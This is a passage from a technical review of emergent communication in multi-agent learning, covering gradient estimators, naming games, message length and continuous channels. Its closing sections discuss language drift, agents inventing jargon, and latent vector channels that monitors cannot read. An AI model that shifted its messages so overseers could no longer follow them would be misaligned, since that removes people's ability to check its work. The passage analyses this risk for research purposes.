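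With one-symbol messages, REINFORCE performed best. Message capacity can't explain this, because a sender that divided the photographs evenly among only 1,000 of its symbols would let the receiver succeed in 94 per cent of rounds. Havrylov and Titov suggest that in this easier game, having no bias matters more than having low variance. This fits what Wang and Bui later found in image compression, where low bias helped most on small problems and low variance on large ones.

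The fivefold difference may overstate REINFORCE's disadvantage. Havrylov and Titov used 128 rounds per update, well below the 512 or 1,024 that Rita and colleagues recommend. Their description of the method also includes no entropy reward, although Kharitonov and colleagues later found a small one crucial. They did tune the learning rate, use a moving-average baseline and rescale the loss to keep its variance steady. They also tried an input-dependent baseline, but it brought no significant improvement.

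Havrylov and Titov chose the straight-through version because the success rate with the plain relaxation fell by up to 20 per cent when the agents switched from blended to discrete symbols.

### Checking the direction of a biased gradient

To test whether the straight-through bias was harmful, Havrylov and Titov moved the weights slightly along the estimated gradient, then slightly the opposite way, and compared the two losses. If the loss is higher after the first move, the estimate points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. After the first 400 updates, the estimate met this condition more than 99 per cent of the time.

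They cite a theorem by Polyak and Tsypkin that a method with this property converges to a critical point, where the true gradient is zero, under certain conditions on the learning rate. Partial pooling codes are critical points too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good code. The result also doesn't cover the first 400 updates, when the agents have to move away from nearly random messages. It applies only to this game, since in the one-bit example the same kind of estimator can point the wrong way on average.

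### When REINFORCE wins with longer messages

According to *Learning what to say and how precisely*, the field usually holds that treating messages as discrete actions makes learning inefficient and often leads to worse policies. The experiments in *VQEL* only partly support this view. The researchers used networks with the same number of weights for REINFORCE and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and tuned the learning rate for each.

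REINFORCE was three to seven percentage points more accurate on all three collections of pictures, even without a baseline. The most obvious difference from Havrylov and Titov's photograph game is the vocabulary. Four symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow 10,000 possible messages, compared with about 10^56 in their game.

The order reversed on the objects encoded as lists of ones and zeros. REINFORCE's accuracy there averaged 51 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, compared with 1 for the straight-through agents. Some REINFORCE runs found a workable code and others collapsed, so the average describes neither outcome well. The REINFORCE senders also used less than half of their ten symbols on average. The researchers explain that these lists have no gradual similarity, so the sender has to learn an essentially arbitrary mapping. With pictures, a message that happens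 to work for one red square may also work for similar ones, so the sender learns more from each success.

### The number game and its unequal conditions

In their 2020 study, Kharitonov and colleagues compared three methods: plain Gumbel-softmax blends, the hybrid estimator, and REINFORCE for both agents. In the number game, the sender used one symbol to convey an eight-bit number, and the receiver started with anywhere from zero to eight of those bits. A run counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

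The success rates look like a clear defeat for pure REINFORCE, but the methods did not compete on equal terms:

| | Gumbel-softmax | Hybrid | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | Over half | Over half | About a fifth |
| Loss | Credit for each bit | Credit for each bit | All eight bits or nothing |
| Rounds per update | 8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
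| Hidden layers | Standard | Three times as large | Three times as large |
| Sender's entropy weight | None | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 1 |

The loss is probably the main reason REINFORCE had a lower success rate. A receiver that knows none of the bits guesses the whole number correctly about once in 256 rounds, so REINFORCE agents got almost no useful feedback at the start, whereas the others could improve one bit at a time. The range of entropy weights also lowered REINFORCE's success rate. High values prevented communication, and the six values tried for its sender included 0.5 and 1. The success rate covers every setting tried, so a method with more bad settings scores lower even if its best setting works well.

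Gumbel-softmax and the hybrid estimator reached similar success rates, but the hybrid agents had larger networks and up to four times as many passes through the data. The hybrid estimator may have needed these advantages to match Gumbel-softmax.

In a second game, the sender saw a picture of two handwritten digits, and the receiver had to classify it. The number of possible classes ranged from 2 to 100. About 80 per cent of Gumbel-softmax runs succeeded. Neither of the other two methods succeeded consistently, which Kharitonov and colleagues attribute to the more complex networks. They do not give success rates for those methods.

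When Kharitonov and colleagues extended the number game to messages of several symbols, they chose the hybrid estimator because it converged fastest. Havrylov and Titov found the opposite with long messages, so relaxations don't always work better when messages are long. However, Kharitonov and colleagues used plain blends instead of the straight-through version, and their sender had only 256 different inputs to describe.

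### Codes that carry little more than the task needs

The main purpose of the 2020 study was to measure how much information successful codes carry. After training, the researchers had the sender always choose its highest-scoring symbol, so the entropy of its messages equaled the information they carried about its input. If the receiver lacks three of the eight bits, the sender needs to transmit only three bits, but it could transmit all eight.

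With all three training methods, successful codes carried little more information than the task required. This was also true in the picture game, where ten classes require 3.3 bits and the vocabulary allowed ten bits. Kharitonov and colleagues call this entropy minimisation. In some runs, messages began with more information than necessary and lost the excess during training, so the agents were not simply failing to discover richer codes. The researchers attribute the loss to the difficulty of coordinating on a larger set of meanings.

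The pattern didn't hold when the receiver was already given all eight bits. The sender's symbols still carried information, but shuffling the messages had almost no effect on the receiver's accuracy. The receiver wasn't using the messages, so training put no pressure on the sender to simplify its code.

With Gumbel-softmax, lower temperatures brought the entropy closer to the minimum. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, found the same relation in four environments. The rank correlation between temperature and entropy ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1.

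However, temperature and entropy still had a correlation of 0.58 in one of their environments that gave the agents full reward whatever they did. Temperature therefore affects entropy even when there is nothing to communicate. Boldt and Mortensen explain this with a model much like the urns in *Learning to signal*, in which every use of a symbol makes it more likely to recur. A higher temperature makes the updates smoother, so the process concentrates more slowly on a few symbols. This self-reinforcement may account for part of what looks like pressure for efficient communication. Longer training and higher learning rates also tended to lower the entropy, so two methods that train for different lengths may produce different codes for reasons unrelated to their gradients.

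A channel that limits information can also prevent agents from learning wrong labels. Kharitonov and colleagues gave every training picture a random label, so the agents could reduce their loss only by memorising. Agents that communicated with real numbers memorised nearly all the labels within 150 passes through the data. After 200 passes, agents trained at a temperature of 10 reached 80 per cent accuracy, while those trained at a temperature of 1 were well below 20 per cent. When only half the labels were random, the agents trained at a temperature of 1 did not learn the false ones and remained accurate on new pictures.

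A low temperature is therefore useful for getting a simple code that resists noise. Researchers who want a rich code need a task that requires one. Lazaridou and colleagues got a two-symbol code from a task that required only one bit.

### Five ways to send bits

Vanneste and colleagues removed many of these inequalities by testing five ways of making messages discrete within one system, DIAL, in which the receivers' gradients train the sender. They gave every method the same networks and settings, after a preliminary search found that the best settings did not depend on the method. The study includes no score-function sender, so it compares only methods that use the receivers' gradients.

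The five methods turn the sender's activation into a bit as follows:

| Method | Receiver reads in training | Slope comes from | Receiver reads in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | Thresholded bit | The activation itself | Thresholded bit |
| DIAL's noise | Noisy fraction | The noisy fraction | Thresholded bit |
| ST-DRU | Noisy bit | The noisy fraction | Thresholded bit |
| Gumbel-softmax | Blend | The blend | Randomly drawn bit |
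| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Randomly drawn bit | The blend | Randomly drawn bit |

ST-DRU, which stands for "straight-through discretise regularise unit", is the researchers' own addition. It adds noise to the activation and sends 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. On the backward pass, it uses the slope of DIAL's sigmoid. For example, if the activation is 1 and the noise is −1.5, the total is −0.5. The receiver then gets 0, whereas plain DIAL would have sent 0.38. The slope is 0.24 in both cases. The receiver therefore trains on real bits from the beginning, while the noise still pushes the sender towards activations far from zero.

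The table gives the average reward over five runs in four of the tests. Higher is better, so −13 beats −23.

| Test | Straight-through | DIAL's noise | ST-DRU | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents compare numbers | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| Ten agents, corrupted bits | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.84 |
| Landmark, Q-learning | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 | −21.5 | −24.2 |
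| Landmark, central critic | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 | −14.1 | −15.2 |

In the first test, five agents had to judge whether they had all seen the same number out of 256. The maximum reward was 5, and guessing would earn 2.5. The plain straight-through estimator nearly reached the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations. The other methods only began to improve after about 15,000 and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best results. These methods add noise, which overwhelms the sender's bits until the activations grow large enough. The straight-through sender adds no noise, so even a tiny activation produces a reliable bit.

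The noise became an advantage when the channel was unreliable. The second test used only two possible numbers and three-bit messages, and the channel flipped a random bit in half the cases. The agents could guard against this with a code such as 000 for one number and 111 for the other, which stay distinguishable after any single flip. All the noisy methods learned codes that mostly or entirely avoided confusion. The plain straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers, and their reward of 5.14 out of 10 was barely better than guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps the sender explore different codes, which the plain straight-through sender cannot do.

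In the landmark game, one agent guides another to a target. The researchers trained the agents' actions in this game either with Q-learning or with a central critic that compares each agent's action with the alternatives. ST-DRU was close to the worst method with Q-learning and close to the best with the central critic, so its ranking depended on how the receiver learned to act, even though the channel was the same.

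An earlier version of the study, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, covered only the number games and the landmark game with Q-learning. It found no method that was best in every test and recommended DIAL's noise, ST-DRU and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax about equally. The 2023 study added three tests with the central critic and recommended ST-DRU for general use, because it was the only method that did not fail in any test.

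That recommendation depends heavily on one of the new tests, in which a single sender guided several listeners. ST-DRU and plain Gumbel-softmax did clearly better there, while each of the other methods failed completely in some of its five runs. In the landmark game with a central critic, ST-DRU led the two Gumbel methods by only one or two points, with standard deviations of three to five. Both Gumbel methods also kept drawing random bits during the tests, and Vanneste and colleagues attribute some of the methods' mistakes to this. Choosing the more likely bit instead, as Kharitonov and colleagues did with symbols, might have narrowed the gap.

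### Discrete messages against real numbers

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) found in one experiment that real-valued messages were less stable than discrete ones, even though exact backpropagation through real values should make training easier. Four senders each watched part of a video of two colliding balls, and each sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The receiver got messages about two collisions and had to decide which had the higher mass ratio and which had the more elastic balls.

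Kaszyński compared discrete messages with a version that replaced each symbol with five real numbers between −1 and 1, running each version 20 times. Accuracy was similar, but five of the real-valued runs collapsed during training and none of the discrete runs did. If both versions were equally prone to collapse, all five collapses would occur in the same version about 5 per cent of the time, so the evidence that real-valued training is less stable is suggestive but not strong.

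The discrete messages also kept information about the two properties more separate. Kaszyński erased one block of the message at a time and measured how far this damaged the receiver's judgement of one property but not the other. The selectivity score was 0.81 with discrete messages and 0.72 with real numbers.

Kaszyński concludes that discreteness stabilises training, but the set-up favoured the discrete version in two ways. Both versions used settings from the discrete experiments, including a schedule that replaced all the receivers with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data. A real-valued channel might need a different schedule or learning rate. The discrete senders also received an entropy reward when a position in the message nearly always carried the same symbol. This reward protects against one kind of collapse and has no obvious counterpart for real numbers.

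The experiment doesn't test how easily agents start communicating either, because the senders began with perception layers from a network that had already learned to make the comparisons without messages. Messages made of real numbers did at least as well as symbols in studies where agents started without this help, such as Carmeli and colleagues' discrimination games and Villanger and Bojesen's Mastermind game.

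### Which method suits which game

The results support different first choices for different games:

| Game | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most a few hundred possible messages | Exact gradient | It far outperformed sampling in the game of Correia and colleagues |
| Pictures, with one symbol or a small vocabulary | Hybrid estimator | It beat the straight-through Gumbel-softmax in two studies |
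| Long messages from a large vocabulary | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | It was faster and more accurate with photographs |
| Bits on an unreliable link | ST-DRU or DIAL's noise | Both learned codes that survive errors |
| No access to the receiver's gradients | Score-function estimator | The other methods need those gradients |

The second row does not apply to inputs without gradual similarity, such as the lists of ones and zeros in *VQEL*, on which the hybrid estimator was unreliable. The plain straight-through estimator is worth trying when the channel is perfect and speed matters, but its failures in the other tests make it a risky default.

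The boundary between the second and third rows is uncertain. Havrylov and Titov used a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols, whereas the *VQEL* agents had a vocabulary of ten and a message length of four. The studies also used different pictures, losses and numbers of distractors. An experiment that varied message length and vocabulary size separately would show which of them makes REINFORCE fall behind.

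Capacity causes a similar problem in comparisons with rounded and codebook messages. *CtD* kept the networks the same and made the vocabularies more similar than the 2022 study of rounding had, but the agents still used their vocabularies differently. Gumbel-softmax agents used about two thirds of their vocabulary on average, while rounding agents used about 1.2 words per concept. The codebook performed best only after a separate stage of learning single concepts, so its advantage depended partly on the training schedule.

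It is also unclear how much of REINFORCE's disadvantage comes from its gradient and how much from the difficulty of starting to communicate. When Eccles and colleagues added rewards for signalling and listening to their digits game, the share of REINFORCE runs that communicated rose from none to all with the same gradient estimator. Havrylov and Titov, Kharitonov and colleagues, and the *VQEL* researchers all trained their REINFORCE agents without such rewards, so a better estimator may not be the only way to close the gap.

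## What the simulations can show about human language and interactive AI

A training method that produces good communication may still be a poor model of how people came to talk, because it can give simulated speakers information that real speakers could never have had.

### Two speakers or one network

A person who says "dog" and sees a friend fetch the wrong animal learns that the word failed, and perhaps how badly. A sender trained through the receiver's gradients also gets an estimate of how much better every other symbol in its vocabulary would have done, without trying them. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, object that an agent can get this information only by looking into its partner's internal states. They add that the method cannot train an agent to talk with a partner whose workings are hidden, such as a person. Rita and colleagues raise essentially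 the same objection.

Lazaridou and Baroni value the separation between agents that a discrete channel provides. Gumbel-softmax training keeps the symbols but gives up this separation. Boldt and Mortensen concede that their two agents are in practice a single network, and they suggest REINFORCE for future work because it makes more realistic assumptions about communication. Unger and Bruni also criticise experiments in which the agents share weights, since each agent is then talking to a copy of itself.

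Brandizzi asks, but does not answer, whether gradients that flow through the channel resemble human cognition at all. Research in psychology and neuroscience suggests that people rely more on memory of particular episodes, on analogy and on learning from others.

Foerster and colleagues had already given a partial reply in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: face-to-face conversation is full of feedback, because listeners constantly show whether they understand and are interested. A sender that gets only a 1 or a 0 at the end of the round has less to learn from than a human speaker. This is a fair criticism of pure reinforcement learning, but it doesn't justify passing the whole gradient. A nod or a frown is closer to a graded score, like the receiver's confidence in the hybrid estimator. A listener who asks "the small one?" gives more than a score, but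 the question still covers only one alternative, not thousands, and the speaker has to understand it.

Another reply is that only the finished code matters, so one could study the discrete messages that agents exchange after training without considering how they arose. This works if different training methods produce codes with the same property, as they do for some properties. For example, Kharitonov and colleagues found with three different methods that successful codes carried little more information than the task required.

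Other properties depend on the training method. Havrylov and Titov measured their senders' perplexity, roughly the number of symbols the sender is choosing between at each position. With the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, perplexity was high and rose with the maximum message length, which they interpret as a sign that the code had several ways to express the same content. With REINFORCE, it rose more slowly. A study of synonyms could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the estimator. Rita and colleagues likewise report that differences between the sender's and receiver's training settings strongly affect the code. The finished code also cannot explain how the first speakers managed to coordinate, because that question is about the learning process itself.

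### A guide and a walker in a grid world

Unger and Bruni tested whether agents trained with ordinary deep reinforcement learning could develop a code in a task richer than a picture-matching game. They adapted BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as going to an object of a given type and colour. The receiver moves around the grid but sees only its own cell and the one in front of it, while the sender sees the whole grid but cannot act in it. Only the receiver knows the instruction, so when there are two possible goals, the sender has to describe more than a route. In the harder worlds, the receiver must open a door, or find a key to unlock one.

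The sender could send a message once every n steps, with n ranging from 1 to 64, the maximum length of an episode. If it sends one at every step, the message can just give the next move, but with longer gaps each message has to cover several moves.

The receiver could always find the object by wandering, so Unger and Bruni counted the steps it took. They compared the pair with a receiver that got no messages and with one that could see everything the sender saw. With frequent messages, the pair performed almost as well as the all-seeing receiver. As the gaps between messages grew, its results moved closer to those of the receiver without messages, and gaps of 8 and 64 steps gave very similar results. Unger and Bruni also report that longer gaps encouraged more abstract meanings, and that in some cases the pair adapted to a new world faster than a single agent did.

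No gradient passed between the agents, but they were not fully separate, because the sender's reward for a message was based on how much reward the receiver's critic predicted. This single number gave the sender the receiver's estimate of how promising the situation was after each message. A person's face might reveal something similar, but a real listener can hide it or get it wrong. Unger and Bruni suspect that relying on this prediction also explains part of the failure with long gaps, where the receiver has trouble predicting its reward accurately.

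### Agreeing on names without any reward

Feedback of any kind may be the wrong starting point. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's point that children learn few of their words from games in which somebody tells them whether their guesses are right. But infants learn early to attend to the same thing as another person. In the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, both agents look at the same object from different angles, each knows that the other is looking at it, and neither receives a reward.

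Each agent sorts what it sees into categories and has a name for each category. A round goes as follows:

1. The sender draws a name for the object, favouring names whose categories fit what it sees.
2. The receiver compares how well the proposed name and its own current name fit what it sees.
3. It accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two fits.
4. After going through all the objects, the receiver updates its categories, and the agents swap roles.

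Here "fit" means the probability that the category would produce the agent's internal representation of the object. Suppose the receiver uses name B, with a fit of 0.5, and the sender proposes A, whose fit for the receiver is 0.2. The receiver accepts A with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the fits were reversed, it would always accept.

The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. The aim is to choose names according to what both agents see:

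weight of a name = prior probability × sender's fit × receiver's fit

The sender draws its proposals in proportion to the first two factors, so they cancel out of the algorithm's acceptance ratio. This leaves only the receiver's fit, which the receiver can calculate alone. In the example, suppose the sender proposes A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. The weights are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B. If the agents repeated the exchange with their categories fixed, the receiver would hold name A about 62 per cent of the time. A single observer who could see into both agents would calculate the same figure.

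Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the whole game, including the learning of categories, samples from the two agents' joint model in this way. In their experiments the result holds only approximately, because each agent also trains its own perception network by backpropagation. They used handwritten digits, which one agent saw rotated by 45 degrees, and photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, rotated by 25 degrees. The table shows how well each agent's categories matched the real ones and how far the agents agreed on names. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

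| Method | Digits: categories | Digits: agreement | Fruit: categories | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Receiver accepts every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| One program sees into both agents | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The agents agreed on names and also categorised the pictures better than they did alone, about as well as a program with access to both. This depended on the receiver being able to reject names. When it had to accept every name, it also adopted the sender's mistakes, and both agents categorised the fruit pictures worse than if they had never communicated.

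The game avoids the gradient problem by assuming that the agents can already direct each other's attention. The receiver already knows what the sender saw, unlike the receiver in Lewis's game, and learns only what to call the object. The names become useful after training, when the receiver could reconstruct the right kind of picture from a name. But the experiments fixed the number of names at ten, the true number of categories, and used single names with no grammar.

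*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to larger groups, where the inference is approximate. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) tested whether human players accept names in this way, but *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) still treats whether real language performs this kind of inference as an open question.

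### Long words for common things

In every human language linguists have studied, frequent words tend to be short. George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern and attributed it to people saving effort. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether two networks would develop the same pattern. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs. As with words, a few inputs were very common. The most frequent came up in 13 per cent of rounds, a thousand times as often as the rarest. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and the researchers kept only the runs with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

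Unlike people, who tend to use shorter words for common things, the networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length. The table gives the average message length with an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighting common inputs more heavily than rare ones.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
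| Networks with a penalty on length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.4 |

Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the cause of the long messages in untrained networks. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages, and their output resembled random typing. But when untrained receivers were given the long messages of the trained code, their internal representations were further apart than for random typing, English words or the shortest possible code. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart from the start, and nothing penalized length. Trained senders often lengthened their messages by repeating one symbol. The choice of gradient estimator did not cause the pattern, which appeared with the hybrid estimator used in the main experiments and with the other methods whenever they succeeded.

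Adding a small penalty for each symbol reversed the pattern. The penalty per symbol was the same for all inputs, so it did not reward Zipf's law directly, but it still favoured short messages for common inputs because those are sent most often. For example, if the most common input has a message of 30 symbols and the rarest has one of 2, swapping them saves more than three and a half symbols per round on average. In one setting, a stronger penalty brought the code close to the shortest possible one, but the agents failed to communicate when the penalty was raised further. Rita and colleagues report that a later study, from 2020, obtained Zipf's pattern by combining pressure on the sender to save effort with a form of laziness in how the receiver interpreted messages.

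These experiments support Zipf's explanation without proving it. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort, which suggests that the networks behave more like people than it seems. But random typing with a small alphabet also produces short messages for common inputs, provided that the common inputs are assigned messages first and no message is used twice. So the fact that common words are short is not enough to show that speakers were saving effort. The networks' preference for long messages was also found with one kind of recurrent network, and might not appear with a different receiver.

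Agents that communicate successfully may still lack many other features of human language. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment that repeated the two-photograph game, then tested the trained agents on patches of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols can't have meant "dog" or "car". The agents were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two pictures.

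Human-like features tend to appear when researchers add human-like constraints. In several studies that Rita and colleagues review, regularly introducing untrained networks made the codes more compositional, because the newcomers learned such codes more easily. This shows that a constraint can produce a feature in these networks. To argue that the same constraint produced the feature in human language, researchers also need evidence that early speakers faced it and that no other cause explains the feature equally well.

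### Whether to make the messages discrete at all

Most simulations give the agents a finite vocabulary, so they can't explain why human language has one. Speech reaches the ear as a continuous sound wave, and listeners have to find the words in it.

*Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (Eloff, Pretorius and colleagues, 2021) had agents communicate through sound. The sender chose up to five speech sounds, including an end marker, from a set of 164, and a speech synthesiser turned them into audio. The program added noise, changed the pitch and speed, and blanked out parts of the signal. The receiver had to recover one of 16 concepts from the altered audio. When each agent learned separately through Q-learning, the average reward reached 0.917 out of 1, which corresponds to about 15 of the 16 concepts.

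In a second test the sender had to convey two concepts at once, each with four possible values, and four of the 16 combinations never occurred in training. The average reward was 0.931 on the familiar combinations and 0.402 on the new ones, where guessing would earn 0.25. The agents had therefore learned to combine sounds only to a limited extent. The reward on new combinations was 0.386 without the lossy channel and 0.413 at the most helpful noise level, which is weak support for Eloff and colleagues' claim that noise is essential for communicating new combinations.

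Although the channel was continuous, the sender chose from a list of discrete sounds, which were produced by a synthesiser designed for human speech. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to communicate through noisy audio, but not how a continuous range of sounds becomes a set of separate ones.

In *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, Geffen Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) replaced the list of symbols with messages made of two real numbers, so ordinary backpropagation could train both agents. Each object had five graded properties, such as size and darkness. The sender got one of ten instructions, each to pick the object with the most or least of one property, and the receiver had to pick the object that fit the instruction. In some versions the receiver saw a different set of objects from the sender, so describing the sender's own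 target would not help.

In the version where each of ten objects was extreme in exactly one way, the receiver chose correctly 64 per cent of the time when both agents saw the same objects and 60 per cent when they did not. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The messages did not form separate groups before training, but afterwards they formed tight clusters, one for each instruction, in seven of the eight versions of the game. The researchers then averaged ten messages from a cluster and sent the result to the receiver. With shared objects, the receiver understood these artificial messages almost as well as real ones, choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved a message gradually from one cluster to another, the receiver's choice changed fairly sharply at the boundary.

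The messages showed no sign of compositionality. If "most" and "big" had separate parts in the code, one could construct the message for "most big" from the message for "least big" and the "most" and "least" messages for another property. Messages constructed this way lowered success by at least 24 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. A network trained to find a more complicated rule did no better.

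Discrete messages can thus form without a discrete channel, and even without the noise that pushed DIAL's messages towards 0 and 1. However, the meanings in this game were already discrete, because the sender's input included a label for one of ten instructions, and ten clusters are a natural way to convey ten labels. In a stronger test, the agents would have to communicate something that varies smoothly, such as a shade of colour, to see whether they still divided it into categories.

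The realism objection also applies fully to training with real numbers, because the receiver's exact error reaches the sender. Experiments on word length or word order can assume discrete symbols with little harm. An experiment meant to explain why words are separate needs a continuous channel and, ideally, agents that learn without sharing gradients.

### Agents that already speak

The practical motive for these games has changed more than the scientific one. In 2017 Havrylov and Titov still needed a way to make an invented code more like English. They proposed penalizing messages that are improbable under a language model trained on English text. They noted that this controls the form of the messages but not their meaning, so the sender could use the word "red" in ordinary-looking sentences to mean something else. To tie words to their usual meanings, they suggested also training the sender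 to caption pictures.

Modern language models can already use English, so developers no longer need signalling games to teach them words or grammar. The older argument that imitating text is not enough still supports training in which words have consequences, but that training can now start with a fluent model. Games between untrained networks now have a smaller role. Rita and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which training language models first on codes invented by networks moderately improved their performance on human languages with little available text.

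Agents that already use a human language can have trouble keeping it. Researchers call this gradual departure language drift. The signalling experiments suggest that we should expect drift when training changes the agents' weights and gives them a shared reward for completing a task, regardless of whether people can follow their messages. Under those conditions, any change to the agents' English that helps them understand each other can spread. Agents whose weights stay fixed may still coin abbreviations during a conversation, but no training turns these into a lasting code.

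Developers also have a reason to penalize long messages, since every token takes time and computation. Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment suggests that two language models trained together under such a penalty would have an incentive to invent short forms for whatever they discussed most often. People do the same in their professions, and Unger and Bruni thought it arguably desirable for artificial agents to develop their own jargon. Such jargon is less desirable, though, if somebody has to check what the agents are doing.

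Invented codes are hard to check. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the task to fieldwork on an alien language, where the analyst may not know how to divide a message into words or whether a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts. With language models, messages that still read as good English may be harder to check. A penalty like Havrylov and Titov's would keep the sentences fluent while their meanings changed, and a human reader would have less reason to be suspicious than with strings of numbers. To detect the change, a monitor would have to compare the messages with what the agents then do.

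### Sending vectors instead of words

Some researchers now remove the discrete channel between language models. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numbers directly to another. Text is slow because the sender has to produce it token by token and the receiver then processes all of it again. Text may also leave out the alternatives the sender considered and how uncertain it was.

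The methods differ mainly in what they send:

- Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input. One method, CIPHER, averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the sender's probabilities.
- Hidden states are the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They include some of the results of the model's processing.
- Key-value caches are the intermediate results that a model stores for each token it has read. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the same text itself.

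CIPHER's message is a blend of symbols, much like a Gumbel-softmax message without the noise, but CIPHER sends the blend as the final message, and the receiver is a model that can interpret it.

Liu estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has room for more than 40,000. This comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because a message of 3,000 tokens has a similar upper limit. A hidden state's capacity also does not show how much useful information it holds or how much of that information the receiver can use. Liu also warns against ranking the methods by their published gains in speed or accuracy, because the studies used different models, hardware and baselines.

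The main drawback is that people can't read the messages. They can check a written exchange between agents for errors and safety problems, but they need special tools to interpret a list of internal numbers. Channels that carry these numbers are also harder to secure, and most require models with the same or compatible architectures. Liu recommends them for closely linked agents that need to work fast and exchange intermediate results no user has to see. Liu recommends text wherever people must oversee the work or different organisations' systems must cooperate.

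As in signalling games, a continuous link between agents can be trained with ordinary backpropagation, if it needs training. But when one agent hands work to another over such a link, people can no longer read the messages that pass between them.

### Where learned codes are still useful

Machines that communicate only with each other over a low-bandwidth link have little need for English. In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose letting agents in future wireless networks develop their own codes for each task. For example, an agent that manages routing and another that manages transmission power might have to work together to improve the quality of a user's video call. The researchers argue that human-designed protocols are poorly suited to such varied tasks.

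Their system ranks the parts of each message by how much they contribute to the task, and when bandwidth falls, it sends only the most important ones. A second training term limits how much information a message carries about what the sender observed. Signalling agents often develop economical codes without such a term, but here the researchers impose economy deliberately. In experiments with data from a hardware prototype, the system improved on existing emergent communication methods by up to 28 per cent, while cutting bandwidth by 46 per cent and computation by 52 per cent. The application needs a compact code but not necessarily symbols, so the messages may be discrete or continuous, and the bandwidth limit applies to the number of entries in each message.

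Discrete symbols are still necessary when the receiver accepts nothing else. Rita and colleagues mention work in which a program learns to write prompts for a large language model. If the program can reach the model only through its text interface, it gets no gradients and has to learn from the results of the prompts it tries, as a score-function sender does. But the language model stays the same while the program learns, so the program doesn't have to coordinate with a receiver that is also learning.
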